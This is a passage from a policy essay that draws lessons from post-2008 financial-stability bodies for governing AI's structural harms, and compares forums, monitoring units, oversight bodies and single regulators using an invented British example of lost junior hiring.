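Failures in the ordinary supervision of individual banks also contributed to the crisis. After the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the FSA had failed in its duty to supervise the bank. Someone watching the whole system might have seen the danger, but a better supervisor of Northern Rock would have seen it too.

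### What each new body can do

The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began work soon afterwards. The UK Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) within the Bank of England through a law that took effect in April 2013. All three can get information from across finance and must look for risks to the system, but their powers differ greatly.

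| Body | What it can order | What it can recommend | How it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPC (UK) | Sets an extra capital buffer for banks. Can direct regulators to change some capital requirements, limits on banks' borrowing and mortgage limits | Other action by the financial regulators, which must comply or explain, and changes by the Treasury to what regulators cover | Reports twice a year |
| FSOC (US) | Can place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision | Stricter rules to other agencies, which must adopt them or explain | Reports to Congress every year |
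| ESRB (EU) | Nothing | Action by governments, regulators and EU bodies, which must act or explain | Issues public or confidential warnings |

The FPC therefore passes all three parts of the coverage test for bank lending. Its twelve voting members include the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which is one of the regulators it can direct. A Treasury official attends without a vote. The ESRB meets the information and duty parts of the test but fails the power part.

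The FSOC is somewhere in between. The Center for American Progress notes that the Treasury secretary chairs it, so its interest in a risk can change with the administration. Its power over non-banks has also had little lasting effect. It used this power on four companies in 2013 and 2014, but a federal judge overturned its decision on one, the insurer MetLife, in 2016, and the council had released the other three by 2018.

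### Evidence on whether they have worked

It is hard to prove that a regulatory body has prevented a crisis. *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven, 2017) compared 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and found that credit, especially to households, grew more slowly where authorities used these policies more. The effects were weaker in open economies with developed financial markets, where borrowers can more easily borrow elsewhere. Slower credit growth is also only a rough guide to how many crises a country has avoided.

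The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut its capital buffer for banks from 1% to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic began, to give them room to keep lending. Banks kept lending, but the government was also guaranteeing many of the loans.

Its hardest test came from pension funds. Many had invested in funds that borrowed to buy British government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply in September 2022, lenders demanded more security and the funds had to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further, much as in the example with the banks. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying more than £19 billion of bonds. The FPC had drawn attention to these funds' borrowing in 2018, but it lacked the power to remove the risk because it could not give orders to the pensions regulator and many of the funds were legally based in Ireland and Luxembourg.

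Regulators later made these funds hold larger reserves. The FPC said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) that this had helped bond markets cope with the conflict in the Middle East. That is plausible, although the FPC was judging its own work. By then it was more worried about hedge funds, which had amplified swings in bond prices as they cut their borrowing.

The ESRB's record suggests that warnings alone work slowly. It warned eight countries about their housing markets in 2016, and three years later it sent formal recommendations to six of them because the risks remained.

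The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 unsettled the wider US banking system, thirteen years after Congress created the FSOC. Hank Paulson, who was Treasury secretary during the 2008 crisis, cites it as an example of how fast trouble spreads from one institution. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who recommends bank supervision as a model for AI, admits that supervisors have sometimes identified a danger without acting effectively. Regulators can also become less attentive to the whole system. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) complained that America's current financial regulators had relaxed capital requirements and "de-emphasized monitoring of systemic vulnerabilities".

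### Debt, cyber-attacks and herding

All three bodies, or people reporting to them, have now considered AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) set out the FPC's general approach. By July 2026, the FPC's main concerns were how AI companies raise money and how AI helps hackers.

AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. Since the index is about half of the world's stock market by value, AI companies made up roughly a quarter of that market. The largest technology companies were also borrowing much more. At the end of 2025, analysts expected these companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by summer 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion.

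Bank of England staff modelled a 45% fall in American share prices over six quarters, caused by disappointment with AI. In this scenario, British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, mostly because borrowing became more expensive. The scenario was less severe than shocks that British banks had already survived in stress tests, which simulate how banks would cope with a crisis. Few of AI's other structural harms have been simulated in a comparable way.

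By November the Bank was more worried. It called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. On the same day, it set out plans to lower capital requirements for British lenders with mostly domestic business. The warning and the plans are compatible, because those lenders may have little to do with AI companies. The FPC was created to guard against crises, but it also has a secondary objective to support growth and employment, so it has to consider how its precautions affect them.

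Another worry is that AI systems might all trade the same way. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations, which would include tests for this "herding". In one project, the Bank will put AI agents in charge of investments in a simulated market and observe how they behave together. For now, trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for research and coding, and little for fully automatic trading. A risk specialist who commented on Finextra's *SEC head warns AI could cause financial crisis* doubted that herding would be a serious problem, since investors make money by having better models than their competitors. That is reasonable for firms that build their own models, but less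 so if most firms rent them from the same few developers.

At an FSOC discussion of AI in May 2026, participants suggested that AI might increase the demand for workers, because people may buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper to produce (FSOC, 2026). They also asked for rules based on broad principles. In its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026), Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised bank guidance issued in April for leaving out generative and agentic AI. In Europe, the ESRB has warned that AI models predict rare events poorly because they learn from past data, according to interest.co.nz.

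The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from many countries but has no power to give orders. By the end of August it had joined Canadian and American regulators in warning about AI, high share prices and cyber-attacks (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). In October it published twelve recommended practices for financial firms, such as having directors oversee the use of AI and assessing the risks of each use before it begins. It also withdrew its July suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because AI agents do not reason as people do (PYMNTS, 2026, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*).

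These practices are sensible, but they mostly cover how each firm manages its own AI. INSEAD Knowledge points out that good risk management at every firm may still leave risks to the whole system, as it did in the bank example.

### Where their remit ends

These bodies monitor the whole of finance, but their concern is threats to financial stability. The FPC's July analysis of AI and the economy left out effects on the labour market, which the Bank will study separately. The FPC does plan to follow employment data as a sign of how quickly businesses are adopting AI, and it would also be concerned if unemployed people stopped repaying their mortgages. But a graduate who never gets a first job probably has no mortgage, so junior posts could keep disappearing for years without causing losses at banks.

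Similarly, the FPC might notice a collapse in taxes on wages if investors began to doubt that the government could repay its debts. In the imagined country where AI companies pay most of the tax, investors would have no such doubts. The FPC could truthfully report that banks were strong and markets calm, and like the other bodies, it would have succeeded by its own measure.

Some dangers to finance are outside these bodies' reach. Gillian Tett reports in *How can we tackle AI's financial risks?* that Agustín Carstens, the former head of the Bank for International Settlements, thinks most financial threats from AI are. For example, banks depend on a few cloud providers, which are technology companies. A British law lets financial regulators oversee such "critical third parties", but in July 2026 the FPC was still stressing the need to put it into practice. Systemic Risk Centre (2025) researchers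 also expect private firms to keep moving ahead of regulators in the use of AI, which may make it hard for regulators to understand what they do see.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Graham Steele, a US Treasury assistant secretary from 2021 to 2024, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that an industry body could play a small part in regulating AI but cannot replace public oversight. He was responding to interest in an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Hassabis had proposed the idea that summer, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Steele's view has some historical support. According to the Cato Institute, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more authority over the securities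 industry's self-regulatory bodies in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in what they did.

Steele is probably right, but his argument is about who should regulate. The FSA was a public regulator and still missed risks that came from many firms at once.

A more useful lesson for structural harms is that regulators need to be able to act before harm appears. An OECD working paper described by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) makes this argument, and argues that governments now face the same difficulties with large technology companies as financial regulators did before 2008. The FPC can raise banks' capital buffer, currently 2%, before anyone has lost money or broken a rule. Most regulators that deal with AI's effects on work, news and elections have to wait for a complaint, a merger or an offence.

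But the FPC can do this only because finance has common measures. Every large bank reports its capital, and regulators know what to change when it is too low. In *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, Clayton and Coppola (2026) used ownership data to estimate which investments were most vulnerable to a wave of forced sales. Their model gave informative results for whole types of asset excluded from its training. They also concluded that such estimates would improve policy even if investors changed their behaviour in response.

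Nobody can do anything similar for human influence. The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose have no agreed danger level, and a regulator would not know which policy change would restore a given amount of influence. Finance also has a last resort, since a central bank can lend or buy bonds in an emergency, as one did in 2022, whereas no institution can temporarily supply citizens with bargaining power they have lost.

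Part of this difference could shrink with time. Capital ratios were common before the 2008 crisis, but they looked healthy at several banks that soon failed, and much of what regulators now know about system-wide risk comes from studying that crisis. Researchers might learn to measure influence too. That would be harder, because there have been many banking crises to study, while no modern society has yet lost its influence to AI, and oversight is meant to prevent the first case.

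Better measures would also not settle what counts as failure. Almost everyone agrees that something has gone wrong when people cannot withdraw their savings or sound businesses cannot borrow, so Parliament could give unelected officials a clear objective and strong powers to pursue it. But some people would call the imagined country a success, and an official with the FPC's powers would have to decide whether they were wrong.

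## Ways to assign responsibility for the whole

A government can make someone responsible for considering AI's structural harms together, even if people disagree about which of them count as failures. Stronger arrangements cost more and take longer to set up, which is a reason to consider how much a weaker one could do.

Most proposals follow one of four designs. In a coordinating forum, regulators share information and plans while each keeps its own powers. A central monitoring unit collects evidence from every field and reports to ministers. An oversight body can require regulators to respond to its findings and may be able to give them orders. A single AI regulator has its own legal powers over AI in every field.

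### Legal tools for cooperation

The American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi compared ways to get agencies to work together in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argued that Congress often gives related tasks to several agencies, and that merging the agencies will not solve the problems this creates. A merger may only move the conflicts inside a larger organisation.

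Consultation is the mildest of their tools, though some forms are stronger than others. The law can let one agency ask another for advice, require it to ask, require it to respond publicly to the advice, or forbid it to act without the other's consent. The licensing of American hydroelectric dams is an intermediate case. The energy regulator must normally include in each license the conditions that fish and wildlife agencies recommend, and it must explain why if it rejects any.

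Agencies can also sign agreements that divide up work or promise to share data. These take little time or effort, but courts rarely enforce them. A joint rule is more binding. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation issued matching standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy, so that carmakers could satisfy both with the same cars. The president can also order executive agencies to cooperate.

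All these tools help agencies use powers they already have. If neither a labour ministry nor a competition authority can slow the loss of junior posts, a joint rule can't either. The tools are more useful when one body has the information and another has the power. For example, Parliament could require the Treasury to consult the labour ministry about hiring of young people before it raises national insurance, and to publish its answer.

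### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain already has a coordinating forum for digital regulation, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom formed it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. Their staff have worked in joint teams on algorithms, online advertising technology and encryption, according to Computer Weekly. In April 2024 the forum began a year-long pilot in which companies could ask a question that fell under more than one regulator's remit and get a single informal reply. The forum has its own chief executive but no legal powers.

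Its members worked together when Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain in 2026. The CMA reminded companies that consumer law applies to AI agents, and said that Meta had made Muse's terms fairer to British users. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the other three regulators issued their own statements. An agent that reads someone's messages and spends their money may concern all four regulators, and they could respond to this one without a new law or body.

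The forum would do much less about the junior posts. None of its members is responsible for employment, taxation or elections, so it lacks most of the relevant information. It has no duty to look for harms outside its members' remits and no power to change those remits. Even within them, the law may limit what regulators can tell each other. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, told MPs and peers that regulators needed legal "gateways" for sharing information, partly so that large companies could not play one off against another.

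The forum could invite more members. The Department for Work and Pensions and the Electoral Commission could join without an act of Parliament, and the meetings would cost little, so expansion is worth trying. But Computer Weekly counted 13 British regulators with remits involving AI. Four members have six working relationships to maintain between pairs, while 13 would have 78. Meetings would probably concentrate on whatever most members had in common, which is more likely to be AI products than young people's wages.

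It is also unclear who would hold the forum to account. In Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report) Debate* (2024), a peer recalled that an earlier parliamentary committee on online safety had recommended a permanent joint committee of both Houses to scrutinise digital regulators, monitor new technology and publish research. Unlike the forum, such a committee could question ministers from several departments about the same problem. In 2026, Australian legislators recommended a standing parliamentary committee on AI, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

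### The central functions Britain promised

In the 2023 white paper, ministers promised central functions that included monitoring how well the policy worked, looking ahead to new risks and helping companies that dealt with several regulators. The function most relevant to structural harms was a register of AI risks across the economy, which officials would use to find risks that crossed regulators' remits or that no regulator covered.

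One witness told the UK Parliament that large language models made these functions more important, because many existing rules take no account of the technology involved.

In February 2024 ministers said they had recruited a team to monitor risks and would consult on the register that year. The Conservatives lost the general election in July, and the government does not seem to have published a register since. A House of Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, but Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that he had still not seen one.

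A register of gaps is not especially hard to compile. Computer Weekly reported that a July 2023 analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and that education and policing were covered by an uneven network of regulators. The institute did this with public information, so a government department, which has better information, could do it too.

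Some of the promised work continues at the AI Security Institute and the AI Economics Institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that Narayan was promoted in July 2026 to a ministerial post in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and now attends cabinet. That role gives Narayan a wide view across government, but neither the minister nor the institutes appear to have a legal duty to publish an assessment of AI's combined effects on work, public finances and politics.

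Narayan's priorities might not lead him to one. He told the committee that a summit in India had been right to concentrate on people's daily experience instead of "abstract, very long-term questions" about how AI might transform the economy. That focus is sensible for protecting children from a harmful chatbot, but a structural harm may take ten years to appear in anyone's daily experience, and by then it may be hard to reverse.

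### What a monitoring unit could and could not do

A well-designed unit would satisfy the first part of the coverage test. It could combine tax records, hiring data and voter surveys without taking any powers away from regulators. However, listing risks separately can reproduce the divisions the unit was meant to overcome. Many registers score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two. Suppose ministers act on any score of 15 or more. The loss of junior posts scores 4 × 3 = 12, lower tax receipts 4 × 2 = 8 and distrust of elections 3 × 4 = 12, so ministers act on none of them. If officials treated the three as one problem with an impact of 5, a likelihood of 3 would be enough to reach 15.

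Governments have a similar difficulty with reports of AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in places that host no developer of the most advanced models and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that were each too small to report. A monitoring unit would have to look for such connections deliberately, perhaps by choosing a few changes each year and following their effects from one field to the next.

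Ministers can also ignore a monitoring unit or close it. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, concluded that Britain did not need an AI regulator. It wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to guide existing regulators, and supported a plan to protect the centre's independence by law, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. Parliament never passed such a law. Ministers renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024, and in 2026 the prime minister broke up the department it had belonged to.

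A unit for AI's structural effects could be more durable than the CDEI if it had the same legal protection as the Office for Budget Responsibility. The Office cannot set taxes or spending, but an act of Parliament requires it to publish forecasts, including ones that embarrass the chancellor. A chancellor who disagrees with them is expected to explain why to Parliament. The AI unit would still depend on ministers to act, but they would find it harder to claim they had not been informed.

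### A body that regulators must answer

Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body that evaluated AI systems in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings. An oversight body would go further than a monitoring unit because someone would have to respond to its findings, as financial regulators must respond to the Financial Policy Committee.

Several proposals would create something similar for AI. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill for an AI Authority that would look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities, monitor risks across the economy and check that regulators were taking account of AI. His *AI Regulation Report* (2025) explains that the authority would have to take a set of principles into account. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a National AI Centre that would lead the DRCF, fill gaps between regulators and make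 sure they had enough resources. Unlike the DRCF, the centre would have a legal basis and a leader with authority over the agenda.

The main danger is to the regulators' independence. Ofcom regulates news broadcasters, so Parliament keeps it at some distance from ministers. If an AI authority under a minister's influence could tell Ofcom how to deal with AI in newsrooms, the government would have a new way to influence the news. Similarly, an electoral regulator should not take orders about chatbots from people standing for election.

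A power to demand answers avoids most of this problem, because each regulator still makes its own decisions. The authority might ask Ofcom what it intended to do about lost visits to news websites, and Ofcom could reply that the CMA was better placed to act. If the CMA then said that Ofcom was better placed, the public record would at least show that neither had taken responsibility.

Regulators might reply politely and change nothing. Parliament could make this harder by setting a deadline, publishing the replies and summoning the heads of bodies that avoided the question. But the European Systemic Risk Board's slow progress on housing suggests that a duty to explain is weak when acting would be unpopular.

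### The Joint Committee's proposal

In September 2026, after more than a year of work, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the law on AI was "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms, but none coordinates the regulation of AI. It also thought that developers were too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations, the most important of which are a dedicated AI bill and an independent oversight body.

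The body would have the power to test AI systems, approve high-risk ones before release, and ban or withdraw those with unacceptable risks. It could also publish mandatory codes, punish organisations that broke them, and order remedies for individuals who could not afford to go to court, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee also wanted to put the AI Security Institute on a legal footing and require developers of powerful models to submit them for testing.

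The proposed body would mostly have powers over companies. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called it a "single AI regulator" in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which is largely accurate. It would also have a coordinating role, but its power to ban a product would not let it tell the Treasury or the CMA what to do.

The proposed body might notice some cumulative effects. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, it would keep a public collection of incident reports, and the committee thought it could identify patterns and coordinate a response across sectors. Suppose 300 employers use recruitment tools built on the same model, and each wrongly rejects two or three disabled applicants a year. No single employer's record would look alarming, but the body would see several hundred similar complaints and could order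 the developer to correct the model.

However, it can find such a pattern only if someone reports the incidents, and nobody would report a trainee post that a law firm never created. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. The body it proposed would have a general duty to monitor AI's harms and risks, but complaints about rights would probably take up most of that body's time unless Parliament told it to look at lawful changes in jobs, markets and politics.

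### The government's response

The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the time the committee reported. Mondaq noted that September that ministers had been hinting at a bill without publishing a consultation. They missed the 14 November deadline for replying to the committee, and their reply later that month did not commit them to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for the AI Security Institute. They said only that they would keep the framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law.

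Sobel has argued that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). Ministers could answer that a hasty law may also be hard to correct. But a government that waits for evidence needs to collect it, so that answer would be more persuasive if they had completed the gap analysis that MPs requested in 2023.

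In November, a second committee, the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. This division of work is sensible, and a similar one could apply to structural harms, with economists supplying much of the evidence. However, the MPs had high-risk systems in mind, and their list of ten weaknesses is mostly about testing, incidents and unsafe releases.

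### Sunstein's commission

The best-known recent plan for a single regulator in the United States is Sunstein (2026), *The AI Regulatory Commission*, a short set of 16 preliminary notes on how one might work. Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office that reviews new regulations under President Obama. He prefers a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, and might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. He is unsure whether it should license AI companies or be funded by them.

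Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president. American commissions have traditionally had some independence because the president could dismiss their members only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. But Sunstein says the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve Board and possibly a few others. He therefore thinks Congress probably couldn't protect the members of an AI commission in this way. The president could publicly promise not to dismiss them without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

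Independence matters particularly for structural harms, because reporting them can be more political than reporting a technical finding, such as that a model can help to make a weapon. A commissioner who reports that AI companies have gained too much influence over elected politicians may be criticising the president's supporters, and the president could dismiss her immediately. A British regulator would not face this constitutional limit, although Parliament could abolish the regulator or cut its budget.

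### Ramzanali and Lenhart's expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart argued for an American agency in December 2026. They compare the country's technology law to software that programmers have patched for years but never rebuilt. Each shortcut saves time but makes the next change harder, a problem programmers call technical debt. In their view, Congress built up a similar "regulatory debt" by relying on laws it had written for other industries and problems.

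Privacy is one of their main examples. Congress passed narrow laws for particular kinds of data, often after a scandal. It protected video rental records in 1988, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee, but gave less protection to many records that are more sensitive. Improvised action on AI has been unstable too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks.

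Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect data and prepare for later technologies. This job is broader than testing the most advanced models and covers some of the ways companies gain power. An agency that oversaw both data and competition might notice that a developer's privileged access to data was keeping rivals out of the market, which a safety inspector would have no reason to investigate.

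### How much a single regulator would cover

Neither American proposal specifically mentions employment or elections. Sunstein suggests his commission might consult the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the White House budget director, but he does not name the Department of Labor or the Federal Election Commission. His notes are brief and he calls them incomplete, so the omissions may mean little. Congress could write the commission's rule-making power broadly enough to cover employers and political campaigns.

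Other proposals have a similar focus. Australia's government announced plans in November 2026 for a regulator that would enforce safety requirements on companies developing the most advanced AI, and the British business committee's version would also deal mainly with dangerous systems. Such a regulator might be very useful against accidents and misuse. For structural harms, it would in effect be another sectoral regulator, with the AI industry as its sector, and its remit would not cover, for example, a law firm that stops hiring trainees.

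A regulator that covered every sector would have the opposite problem. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that it might lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on very different uses. They write for a law firm that advises businesses, but the point is fair. The regulator could employ separate teams for health, work and elections or, as they recommend, rely on existing regulators. Either way, it would have to coordinate them, a problem Freeman and Rossi expected to remain after a merger.

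To pass the coverage test for the junior posts, a comprehensive regulator would also need something like the Treasury's power to tax, which Parliament is unlikely to give it. Without that power, it could perhaps restrict AI systems that do trainees' work, but this would make legal advice more expensive for everyone in order to protect some jobs. It could therefore still fail the test.

### Whether one body is easier to capture

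Companies have many reasons to influence a regulator that can block their products. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have let companies pay their models' evaluators and made it hard to block a dangerous model. Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill after a leak led to criticism. OpenAI has argued that Britain should replace its sectoral approach with rules specific to AI. It may be right, but a company that supports regulation may also hope to shape it.

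But not all the companies expect a regulator to serve them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A single regulator could also afford specialists that a small body such as the EHRC could not, so it would depend less on companies to explain their products. And journalists would find it easier to follow one important regulator than a dozen minor ones.

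Funding and control over appointments probably matter more than the number of bodies. AI companies would have little leverage over Sunstein's commission if they paid for it through a compulsory levy set by Congress, but much more if they could negotiate their contributions each year. If the president could dismiss all five commissioners, any company with influence at the White House would have an easy way around them. Having several agencies would add little protection if the president could dismiss their leaders too.

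### The same fall in hiring under each design

In an invented British example, the number of people hired into first jobs falls from 600,000 a year to 400,000 within 18 months. The missing recruits would each have earned £30,000. At 2025/26 rates, they and their employers would have paid about £8,600 per job in income tax and national insurance. If none of these 200,000 people finds other work, the government loses about £1.7 billion a year, not counting any extra tax it collects on employers' profits. Many of them conclude that no party will help them, and false stories spread online that AI companies fixed the last election. The share of people under 25 who trust elections to be fair falls from 65% to 50%.

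Under present arrangements, the tax authority would see fewer people on payrolls, the Treasury lower receipts, and the Department for Work and Pensions more young people claiming benefits. The Electoral Commission could learn about the loss of trust from surveys. Each might notice its own problem within months, but none would be required to connect it to the others.

| Design | Who would notice the connection | Who would have to answer | Who could act |
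|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating forum | Members, if the labour, tax and electoral bodies had joined | Nobody | Each member within its existing powers |
| Central monitoring unit | The unit's staff | Ministers, if the law required a reply | Ministers and existing regulators |
| Oversight body | The body's staff | The departments and regulators it questioned | The same departments and regulators |
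| Single AI regulator | Its staff, if its remit included jobs and politics | The regulator | The regulator over AI products, and ministers over taxes and benefits |

The DRCF would probably miss this event, since none of the bodies with the figures is a member. An enlarged forum might notice it. An official from the tax authority could mention the fall in young people's pay at a quarterly meeting, and someone from the Electoral Commission might recognise the same age group in its survey. They could then write a good joint paper, but ministers would not have to act on it.

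A monitoring unit would be responsible for looking for connections between harms in different sectors. It would also have to say whether it thought AI had caused them and how confident it was, though economists could dispute the cause for years. The unit could still report promptly that young people were losing work and losing confidence in elections at the same time, and suggest help that made sense whatever the cause.

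An oversight body could send the same evidence to the Treasury, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Electoral Commission, and give them three months to reply. The Treasury would have at least one practical option, because employers already pay no national insurance on most of the pay of employees under 21, and the chancellor could extend this relief to everyone under 25. The extension would save an employer £3,750 a year on a £30,000 salary. But a firm that can use an AI system to do the work for £5,000 would still save money by not hiring, so the relief might mostly go to employers who would have hired someone anyway.

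A single AI regulator would attract much of the public's anger, whether or not it could do anything. If it dealt only with developers, it would know which models they had released but not how many trainees their customers had stopped hiring. Other bodies might also do less, believing that anything involving AI was now the regulator's job. Even if Parliament gave it the power to correct a chatbot that spread false stories about the election, it could not persuade an unemployed graduate that voting was worthwhile.

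The oversight body would have no power to create jobs either. But if the chancellor decided against the tax relief, she would have to give her reasons in public, and voters could judge them at the next election.
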